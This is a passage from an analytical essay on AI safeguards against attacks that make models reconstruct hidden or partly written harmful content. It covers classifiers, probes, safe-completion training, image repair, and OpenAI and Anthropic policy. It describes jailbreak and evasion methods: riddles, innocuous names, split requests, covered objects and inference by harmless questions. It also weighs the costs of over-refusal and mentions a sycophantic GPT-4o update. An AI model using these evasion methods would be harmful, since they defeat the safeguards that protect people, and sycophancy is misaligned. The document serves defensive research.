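Here $q_{k+j}$ is the probability the model gives to a token at position *k* + *j*. The training also penalises the model for drifting too far from the original, which protects its other abilities. Each refusal finishes with an end marker, so even if an attacker controls the opening, the reply should stop after a few dozen words. The training used 3,000 harmful questions and took about 12 minutes on two graphics processors. Xie and colleagues report that it substantially lowered attack success rates while preserving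 the model's coding and maths abilities.

The argument for MOSA assumes that users can write only the request. On a service that accepts partly written replies, an attacker using DIJA can fix text throughout the reply, including the middle, which MOSA relies on. A2D doesn't make that assumption, so it looks like the better choice for such services.

### Classifiers that read the output

An output classifier is a separate model that checks what the main model has generated, whatever the user asked or hid. Azulay and colleagues tested a small one, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, on their picture attacks. It flagged most of the harmful answers and few of the refusals.

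They ran this check only on the cipher, so it is evidence about decoded requests rather than inferred ones. The result should carry over reasonably well to the replaced objects, because models were told in the attack to work out the missing term first, and a model that does so often writes the term down. But a low rate of flagged refusals is not a false-alarm rate, since a guard that rarely flags "I can't help with that" might still flag a harmless chemistry lesson.

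Anthropic has published much better figures on false alarms. Its Constitutional Classifiers are trained on artificial examples based on written rules about what to allow and block. The first version had one classifier for requests and another for replies. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that this version required 23.7% more computing and led to 0.38% more refusals of harmless queries. In a public contest to break it, participants found one universal jailbreak, a method that works across many questions.

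Later testing showed that a safeguard that reads only the reply can be fooled. Attackers had the model answer in riddles or use innocent names for sensitive chemicals, so the reply looked harmless without the request that explained the code. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then rereads it with the reply as the reply grows. This also helps when an attacker has split up the request, because the model often puts the pieces together in its answer.

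Disguises of this kind usually make the answers worse. Two attacks that combined a split request with a disguised reply lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA's hardest questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two attacks suggests that other disguises might reduce accuracy less.

The table compares the older design with three that read the whole exchange. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

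| System | Added computing, older system = 100 | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

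The second row is weak evidence by itself. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks, so finding two could easily be chance. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate, and that difference is much harder to attribute to chance. The comparison is still imperfect because the protected models differed and some of the test questions and rewards for participants changed.

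Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system, which refused 0.05% of queries (one in 2,000), with the first version, which refused 0.38%. But their rebuilt copy of the older design refused only 0.073%, so little of the improvement came from replacing separate classifiers with the final system. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, which would make the false alarm rate even lower than 0.05%.

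The final system saves computing by starting with a probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the protected model has already calculated. If $\psi_t$ stands for the model's internal numbers at token *t*, and *W* and *b* are what the probe has learned, it estimates the probability of harm as

$$p_t=\sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t+b)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a full classifier, which then shares the decision.

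A probe might be especially useful for hidden referents. If the model has inferred that the man is holding a lock pick, its internal numbers may reflect this even when neither the request nor the reply mentions one. Azulay and colleagues found traces of "weapon" inside a model shown a banana, which is encouraging, but the refusal signal was weak in a larger version of that model, so developers can't assume a probe for harm would respond. Cunningham and colleagues' test questions all concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results don't show how well a probe would handle a covered object in a photograph.

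### Training a model to judge its own reply

Safe-completion training builds the same idea into the model instead of adding a checker afterwards. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between answering fully, giving general guidance without the dangerous details, and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. Given the pyrotechnics request that o3 had answered in full, GPT-5 withheld the specifications, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

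A model would learn to do this because its reward is safety multiplied by helpfulness. With invented scores, for example, a full answer with helpfulness 1 and safety 0 gets a reward of 0, a bare refusal with helpfulness 0.2 and safety 1 gets 0.2, and a general overview with helpfulness 0.7 and safety 1 gets 0.7. But an answer that reveals slightly too much, with helpfulness 1 and safety 0.8, gets 0.8, which is more than the overview. The method therefore relies on the safety score dropping steeply as soon as an answer becomes useful for doing harm.

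Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its remaining mistakes were also less severe. By contrast, *ALTSTEER* describes a method that makes a model's refusals more constructive without changing which requests it refuses. That would do little for a covered lock pick, where the problem is that the model may not refuse.

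Neither result shows how well a model evaluates a reply about something it had to infer. The model still has to detect that its own answer is harmful. GPT-5.2, which came after GPT-5, answered some of the requests in which objects had been replaced, though it might have answered many of them even without the replacement.

### Repairing a picture while the model draws it

A safeguard can also check a generated image before it is finished. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects the image near the end of generation, when its content is recognisable. An auditor model classes the image as safe, nudity or violence, and marks any unsafe area. The safeguard then uses completion itself, with an inpainting model that proposes five replacements for the marked area.

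The system scores replacement *i* as

$$u_i=(S_i-S_0-0.01)^+\cdot\mathbf{1}[P_i\ge\tau_P]\cdot\mathbf{1}[F_i\ge\tau_F]\cdot B_i$$

$S_i$ and $S_0$ are the safety scores with and without the repair, and the superscript plus sets negative values to zero. $P_i$ measures visual quality and $F_i$ how well the picture still fits the request, and each must reach a minimum τ. $B_i$ is the auditor's confidence that the repair has suppressed the unsafe content. The system uses the replacement with the highest score. If all five replacements score zero, it keeps the flagged picture. A developer who cared more about safety than image quality would have it show no picture instead.

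The repairs helped older generators more than newer ones. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one attack's success rate fell from 8.25% to 1.94%. On the newer FLUX.1-dev, a different attack's success rate fell only from 8.25% to 6.99%. In a separate test, the auditor wrongly flagged about 3% of safe pictures and missed 22% of those with nudity. Each inspection that leads to a repair adds seven or eight seconds on the older generators and about 20 on FLUX.1-dev, while a picture that passes needs only one quick check.

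### Harm that the output doesn't show

GuardPaint's auditor would have had no reason to stop the invented face of the Minneapolis agent. The picture showed an ordinary man with no nudity or violence, and the harm came from presenting him as the person behind the mask. A more accurate auditor would not help, because nothing in the picture shows that the face is a guess or that somebody had covered the original. An auditor also can't detect a lack of consent, because a picture of a woman in a bikini looks the same whether she posed for it or a stranger used an AI model to undress her.

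To catch these cases, a system has to compare the finished picture with the one the user uploaded. If the upload shows a masked man and the result shows his bare face, the model must have invented the part the mask covered, and the system can block the result without knowing what he looks like. This is the exchange classifier's approach applied to images, and it would also work on redacted faces and clothed bodies.

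Text can depend on a picture in the same way. An output classifier would detect nothing harmful in a reply that tells the user to "hold it at this angle and turn gently". An exchange classifier would do better, but only if it also received the photograph, and if a patch covered the tool, it would still have to infer what "it" refers to. Even strong models are unreliable when the harm lies in a combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29% of harmful pairs made up of individually harmless images. An exchange classifier still has one advantage over a check on the request, because the reply is further evidence of what is under the patch. If the photograph shows a man kneeling at a door, he might be holding a key, but a reply about feeling for each pin in the lock makes that very unlikely.

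## Whether refusals should cover inferred content

Before a developer builds any of these safeguards, someone has to decide which completions it should stop. OpenAI already tells its models not to fill in missing parts of a user's dangerous material. The argument for that rule is good when the completion would work as instructions, but it is weaker for covered faces, because a wrong guess about a person can do as much harm as a right one.

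### The rules as written

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets a model translate, summarise, classify or correct a passage that the user already has, even if the model would refuse to write it from scratch. But the model "should not create or infer missing parts of the user's disallowed content", and it may not use a title or a web address to find the rest. If a user pastes in seven of the eight steps of a dangerous procedure, the model may translate those seven but may not supply the eighth.

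OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains very little from a translation, which many other tools could produce. This reasoning doesn't apply to a step the user lacks. OpenAI also has a decoding rule that treats content "written backwards, enciphered, in another language" the same as content in plain words.

This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The listed changes don't mention this rule, but both revisions also included small edits that OpenAI didn't describe. The rules describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which the rules prohibit.

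OpenAI has an older category for guesses about people, ungrounded inferences, which its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) defines as "inferences that are not justified by the information the user has provided". One example is saying what job a woman in a photograph has. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse such requests about people, which it called "a conservative approach" and hoped to relax in low-risk cases. The model also refused more than 98% of requests to identify people in photographs. The later *GPT-4o System Card* includes ungrounded inferences among the risks that outside testers explored.

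OpenAI tells models not to complete dangerous material, because the completion might be right. It also tells them not to make ungrounded inferences, because these might be wrong. This second rule applies to drawing the jaw behind a mask, since nothing in the picture shows what the jaw looks like. It doesn't apply to naming the covered lock pick, because the man's posture and the door are evidence for it.

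Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets rules for users and doesn't specify what Anthropic's models should refuse. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Anthropic forbids facial recognition that tracks people without their consent. It also forbids users to identify, "unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass or harm them. Journalism and content moderation are exempt, provided the user has none of the forbidden purposes.

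A model can seldom check a user's purpose, because a reporter and a stalker might upload the same photograph with the same words. Anthropic's ban on nonconsensual intimate images applies whatever the user's purpose, and it explicitly includes AI-generated images, so it also covers a body the model invented.

### The argument

The case for a rule like OpenAI's has four steps:

1. A developer should make a model refuse when its output would do serious harm or help someone else do it.
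2. An output that the model reconstructed can do the same harm as one that the user requested outright.
3. So content doesn't become acceptable just because the model inferred it.
4. The model can recognise what it is supplying.

If all of this is true, refusals should cover inferred content as well as explicit content.

### Whether harm is the only reason to refuse

OpenAI gives an example in which refusing prevents almost no harm. A user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should give him the formula and the answer, about 4.2 cubic metres, unless he has said that he wants to build the bomb. Anyone with a calculator could work this out, but OpenAI would have the model refuse in that case because helping would be "an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior".

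So models have a reason to refuse besides preventing harm, which is to avoid endorsing wrongdoing, but it doesn't exempt inferred content. If the user with the lock-pick photograph says that the house belongs to his neighbour, helping him would endorse a burglary whether or not a patch covers the pick. If the pick is covered and he doesn't mention the neighbour, the model can't endorse a plan it doesn't know about, and the case for refusing depends on what the instructions it gives would enable.

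The patch itself is weak evidence of bad intent, because people also blur number plates, crop out their children and upload stained scans. OpenAI also tells models to assume good intentions when a user's aim is unclear, and not to decide whether to refuse by questioning users about their aims. A model that followed those instructions couldn't treat every gap as suspicious, so it would have to consider the content it was about to fill in.

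### How much the model adds

A reconstructed output may do less harm than a requested one if the user already had most of the content. A simple way to measure the model's contribution is to compare its chance of filling the blank correctly with the user's own chance:

$$\text{added information in bits}=\log_2\frac{\text{model's chance}}{\text{user's chance}}$$

If the model would be right half the time and the user one time in 1,000, the model is 500 times as likely to be right and adds about 9 bits. If the model would be right 90% of the time and the user could already guess right half the time, the model adds only 0.85 bits.

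In the lock-pick example, the user placed the patch himself, so his chance of naming the tool is already 1 and the model adds nothing by naming it. All the harm comes from the instructions that follow, which he didn't have. However, a hidden answer is something the user lacks, and so is a hidden fact unless he has the original.

The formula has a flaw that matters when the user's chance is very low. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, use the same kind of ratio to compare how strongly someone believes the right answer before and after consulting a model. Going from 10% to 90% gives 3.2 bits, but so does going from 0.1% to 0.9%, which leaves the person almost certain to be wrong. They therefore multiply by the final belief:

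$$\text{leak}=p_{\text{after}}\,\log_2\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

On this measure, the rise to 90% counts as 2.9 bits and the rise to 0.9% as 0.03 bits. The 9 bits in the first example become 4.5.

Even the corrected measure depends on which user is assumed. A chemist may be able to fill a blank that a beginner can't, and it is usually unclear which of them is using the model. A developer could assume a fixed reference user, such as a beginner with a search engine, but the figure would be too low for some users and too high for others.

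It also matters whether the user can check the answer. If he can test each attempt safely and the model has an independent 50% chance of being right each time, five attempts will include a right answer about 97% of the time. But if acting on a wrong answer could injure him, a model that is right half the time may be of little use.

Finally, the number of bits measures how much of the result the model contributed, not how harmful the result would be. A missing word in a bread recipe can carry as many bits as one in a recipe for poison, so somebody still has to judge the harm.

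A user who writes most of a document may not be solely responsible for the rest, even if the model only finishes what he started. Search engines similarly suggest ways to complete a query as the user types, and companies moderate those suggestions even though the user typed the first words. In *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, Jhaver (2026) studies how people make sense of this moderation and asks who should have the authority to do it. The moderation suggests that companies don't think starting a query makes the user solely responsible for how their system completes it.

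### When the completion is false

A model that infers the wrong missing step gives the user a procedure that probably won't work. This weakens the case for refusing, roughly in proportion to how often the model is wrong. Some case remains because neither the model nor its developer can reliably tell in advance which completions are wrong. Adding "probably" to the reply doesn't make it safer, since correct instructions work just as well with a hedge.

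When a completion identifies a real person, a false one may be worse than none. Glukhov and colleagues count only movement towards the correct forbidden answer, and say a provider needn't worry if a malicious user becomes certain of a wrong one. That makes sense for a weapon, because someone confident of a useless recipe is less dangerous than someone with a working one. But the reasoning fails for the masked agent in Minneapolis, where people who became certain of a wrong name caused the trouble.

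Suppose an innocent man's neighbour thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the man is the agent, then raises this to 90% after seeing an AI picture that resembles him. Glukhov and colleagues' measure would count no leak, because the belief is false. A measure suited to real people would have to count any large change in what others believe about an identifiable person, whether or not the change makes their beliefs more accurate.

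Privacy rules don't always cover this kind of harm. OpenAI tells models not to provide private or sensitive information about people, "even if the information is available somewhere online". An invented face doesn't clearly count as such information, because it contains no information about the agent. The older category of ungrounded inference covers it much better. Anthropic also forbids users to create or spread misleading information about a person, which would cover posting an invented face as the agent's real one. That rule may not cover a user who asks for the face out of curiosity and shows it to nobody.

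### Whether the model can tell

The evidence that models recognise what they are supplying is mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused most of the pictures in which researchers had replaced a dangerous object, while two Qwen models gave full answers to more than half of those they understood. After retraining, LLaDA learned to leave harmful blanks empty even when most of the document was already written. Developers therefore seem able to teach this recognition, though some have taught it much better than others.

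OpenAI already expects models to act on things that nobody has stated. In one of its examples, a user says he has lost his job, can't pay the rent and wants to know where to buy a rope. He doesn't mention suicide, but the model should respond to the risk and not simply send him to a hardware store. OpenAI's models may not always manage this, but a company that asks them to infer a danger to the user can reasonably ask them to do the same for the neighbour.

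If a model can't recognise what it is supplying, it can't apply the rule itself, but a separate system that reads the reply might be able to. The model's failure would affect which system should enforce the rule, but it wouldn't show that the content is acceptable. For a redacted face, as with the Epstein files, the model can apply the rule if it notices that the face is covered.

### What refusing costs

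Historians, archivists and moderators all need to fill in missing content, and a rule that made models refuse all completion would seriously hinder their work. OpenAI's rule is much narrower and covers only gaps in content that a model may not write. A model may fill the gaps in a broken inscription, a water-damaged letter or a faded parish register. It would have to refuse only when the missing part was dangerous in itself, such as a burnt line in an old manual on explosives.

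Some of the harm from refusing to supply inferred content would come from mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users make 100,000 requests to fill gaps in documents and that 100 of them are after something dangerous. A safeguard that catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the others would make 95 correct refusals and 999 wrong ones, so about nine refusals in ten would go to honest users. If it wrongly stopped only 0.05% of the others, about a third of refusals would be wrong. Even a false alarm rate as low as 1% could therefore determine whether the rule is worth having.

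If a user posts a slur with most of its letters replaced by asterisks, a moderator has to work out the word to judge the post. OpenAI names moderation as a legitimate use and allows models to classify harmful text, but it forbids them to infer the missing parts, with no "good cause" exception for research or analysis. Taken literally, this would stop a model from helping the moderator.

The sensible reading is that a model may infer the word but should not write it out. It can label the post as hateful without printing the slur, and it can tell an archivist that the burnt line probably gave a temperature, without guessing the number. This keeps much of the value of completion, although it won't satisfy a historian who needs the number.

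Some rules about people deny users useful help because developers make them too broad. Before OpenAI released GPT-4V, it worked with Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind and low-vision people. OpenAI reports that by September 2023 about 16,000 testers were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what people's faces looked like, including those of relatives who had died. OpenAI planned to let the tool describe faces without naming anyone. A rule against reconstructing hidden faces would still allow these descriptions, because the faces were in plain view.

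Companies can also avoid refusing some legitimate users by checking who they are. Anthropic lets people in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, and a similar arrangement could let a museum work with dangerous old documents. This is compatible with OpenAI's refusal to accept a good cause as an excuse, because an application lets the company verify before the conversation starts that someone is a historian, which anyone could claim in a chat.

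### Inference in small pieces

If models had to refuse everything from which a user could infer something dangerous, they would have to refuse almost everything. Database designers have known a version of this as the inference problem since the 1970s. Suppose a company's payroll database gives salary totals for groups of five or more people but never one person's salary. An employee asks for the total for all 12 people in her office and gets 600,000. She then asks for the total for the 11 who have no parking space and gets 510,000. She knows that only the manager has a parking space, so she can work out that the manager earns 90,000.

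The company's rule allowed both answers, and she subtracted one total from the other to get the manager's salary. The company might have stopped her by keeping a record of her questions, but not if a colleague had asked one of them. It could also add random errors to the totals. Errors of 20,000 or so would hide the manager's salary fairly well but make the totals less useful to everyone else.

Glukhov and colleagues apply this idea to language models. They distinguish a security adversary, who tries to make a model write a forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who asks questions that look harmless and works out the forbidden answer from the replies. Someone who wants to defraud older people, for example, could ask separate questions about loneliness, trust and bank transfers without mentioning fraud.

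The test used hazardous multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. A small model acted as the attacker and questioned a larger one, with a safety filter on both the questions and the replies. Harmless-looking questions leaked more than an ordinary jailbreak in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In one of the biology tests, the average leak was 0.95 for the harmless-looking questions and 0.43 for the jailbreak. The filter raised 0.34 flags per attack for the harmless-looking questions and 1.15 for the jailbreak. These models date from 2024, but the problem doesn't depend on any weakness that better refusal training would fix.

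Glukhov and colleagues also show what a guaranteed defence would cost. Their example is a system that gives the model's real reply with probability *t* and otherwise returns nothing. To keep the expected leak from one question below a limit ε, it sets

$$t=\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\text{largest expected leak from any single question}},\,1\right)$$

If the limit is 0.5 and the worst question could leak 2, the system replies one time in four. If it must keep the total below 0.5 over ten questions, and the leaks add up, each question gets a limit of 0.05 and the system replies one time in 40. Honest users who ask about the same subject also get one reply in 40, because the system can't distinguish them from dishonest ones. A developer might accept this for a few questions about weapons, but would be unlikely to accept it for chemistry in general.

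This is a good argument against trying to stop every inference a user might make, but not against refusing reconstruction requests. The user who covers the lock pick wants the model to make the inference and write down the result, so the harmful instructions appear in the reply. In Glukhov and colleagues' terms, he is a security adversary. They make the same point about attacks that split a harmful word into pieces for the model to put together, where the output is still forbidden and a filter can block it.

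A workable limit, then, is for refusals to cover what the model itself infers and supplies, but not what the user could later work out. The limit isn't sharp, because a user can have a model do nearly all the work and take the last step alone. The leak measure can show how close the model has brought the user to the answer. Developers have to look for such users across many conversations, since no single reply reveals them. OpenAI leaves monitoring for unusual activity to its wider systems rather than to the model.

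### Three possible rules

A model could apply the same standard to inferred content as to visible content, so that hiding something wouldn't change whether it refuses. Another option is to be more lenient when users want to complete their own material, on the grounds that they already have most of it. A third is to keep the same standard in general but refuse to reconstruct hidden facts about real people, even when the output would be harmless in another setting.

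The table shows how each rule would apply to four requests.

| Request | Same standard | More lenient with users' own material | Stricter about real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to use the covered lock pick | Answer as if the pick were visible | Name the pick, but answer the rest as if it were visible | Same standard applies |
| Restore a burnt step in an old explosives manual | Transcribe the rest and withhold the step | Supply the step | Same standard applies |
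| Draw the face behind an agent's mask | Unclear | Draw a face | Refuse |
| Restore a torn photograph of the user's grandmother | Restore it | Restore it | Refuse, unless the rule exempts damage |

The same standard works sensibly for the lock pick and the manual. The model needn't refuse every question about lock picks, since hobbyists and locksmiths ask about them too. If it would explain in general terms how a visible pick works, it can do the same for a covered one. If it would refuse because the user has mentioned his neighbour's house, it should refuse whether or not a patch covers the pick. A matched comparison would also show whether a model follows this standard.

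The masked agent is harder because it isn't clear which direct request to compare it with. A request to draw a man of about 40 is harmless, but a model might well refuse to reveal what this particular agent looks like. The finished pictures could be identical, so a standard based on the output alone can't decide the case.

Being more lenient with users' own material would help the historian with the burnt manual, but the model can't distinguish her page from one that someone wrote yesterday with a gap in it. Partly blank documents of that kind got LLaDA and Dream to answer most of the harmful requests they had refused, and a lenient rule would allow such answers by design.

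A developer could limit the damage by allowing only completions that add less than one bit, so that the model no more than doubles the user's chance of being right. The historian could then get help with a half-legible word that she could nearly read herself, but not with the whole missing step she needs. The lenient rule would therefore add little to OpenAI's existing permission to translate and transcribe, but removing the limit would let anyone use the rule to get instructions. Verified access for historians seems a better solution.

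The best reason to be stricter about real people is that the person pictured takes no part in the conversation. A user who gets a wrong recipe has at least chosen to rely on it, but the two men named Grove had no say in what strangers asked Grok to draw.

The main drawback of the stricter rule is that it would also stop a model from restoring the torn photograph of the grandmother. The new part of her face will be invented too, but her family knows what she looked like, and the picture doesn't link anyone to wrongdoing. A reasonable exemption would let models fill in accidental damage, such as a tear, but not anything that someone chose to cover with a mask, clothes or a black box. A user could get round this by painting a fake tear over a mask, but a safeguard that checks the whole photograph might detect that the man in it is wearing tactical gear.

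The cases support the same standard for instructions and other dangerous content, and a stricter rule for anything that someone has deliberately covered on an identifiable person. OpenAI's ban on inferring missing parts is already close to that standard. Its treatment of ungrounded inferences resembles the stricter rule, though that category was broad enough to include guesses about a stranger's job.

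The stricter rule has to apply to wrong guesses as well as right ones, or the refusals will reveal the answer. Suppose a user uploads a picture of a masked man whose name badge the model can read, then names eight neighbours one at a time, asking whether each is the man. If the model answers "no" seven times and declines to comment once, the refusal identifies the man, giving the user the same 3 bits of information as the name would have.
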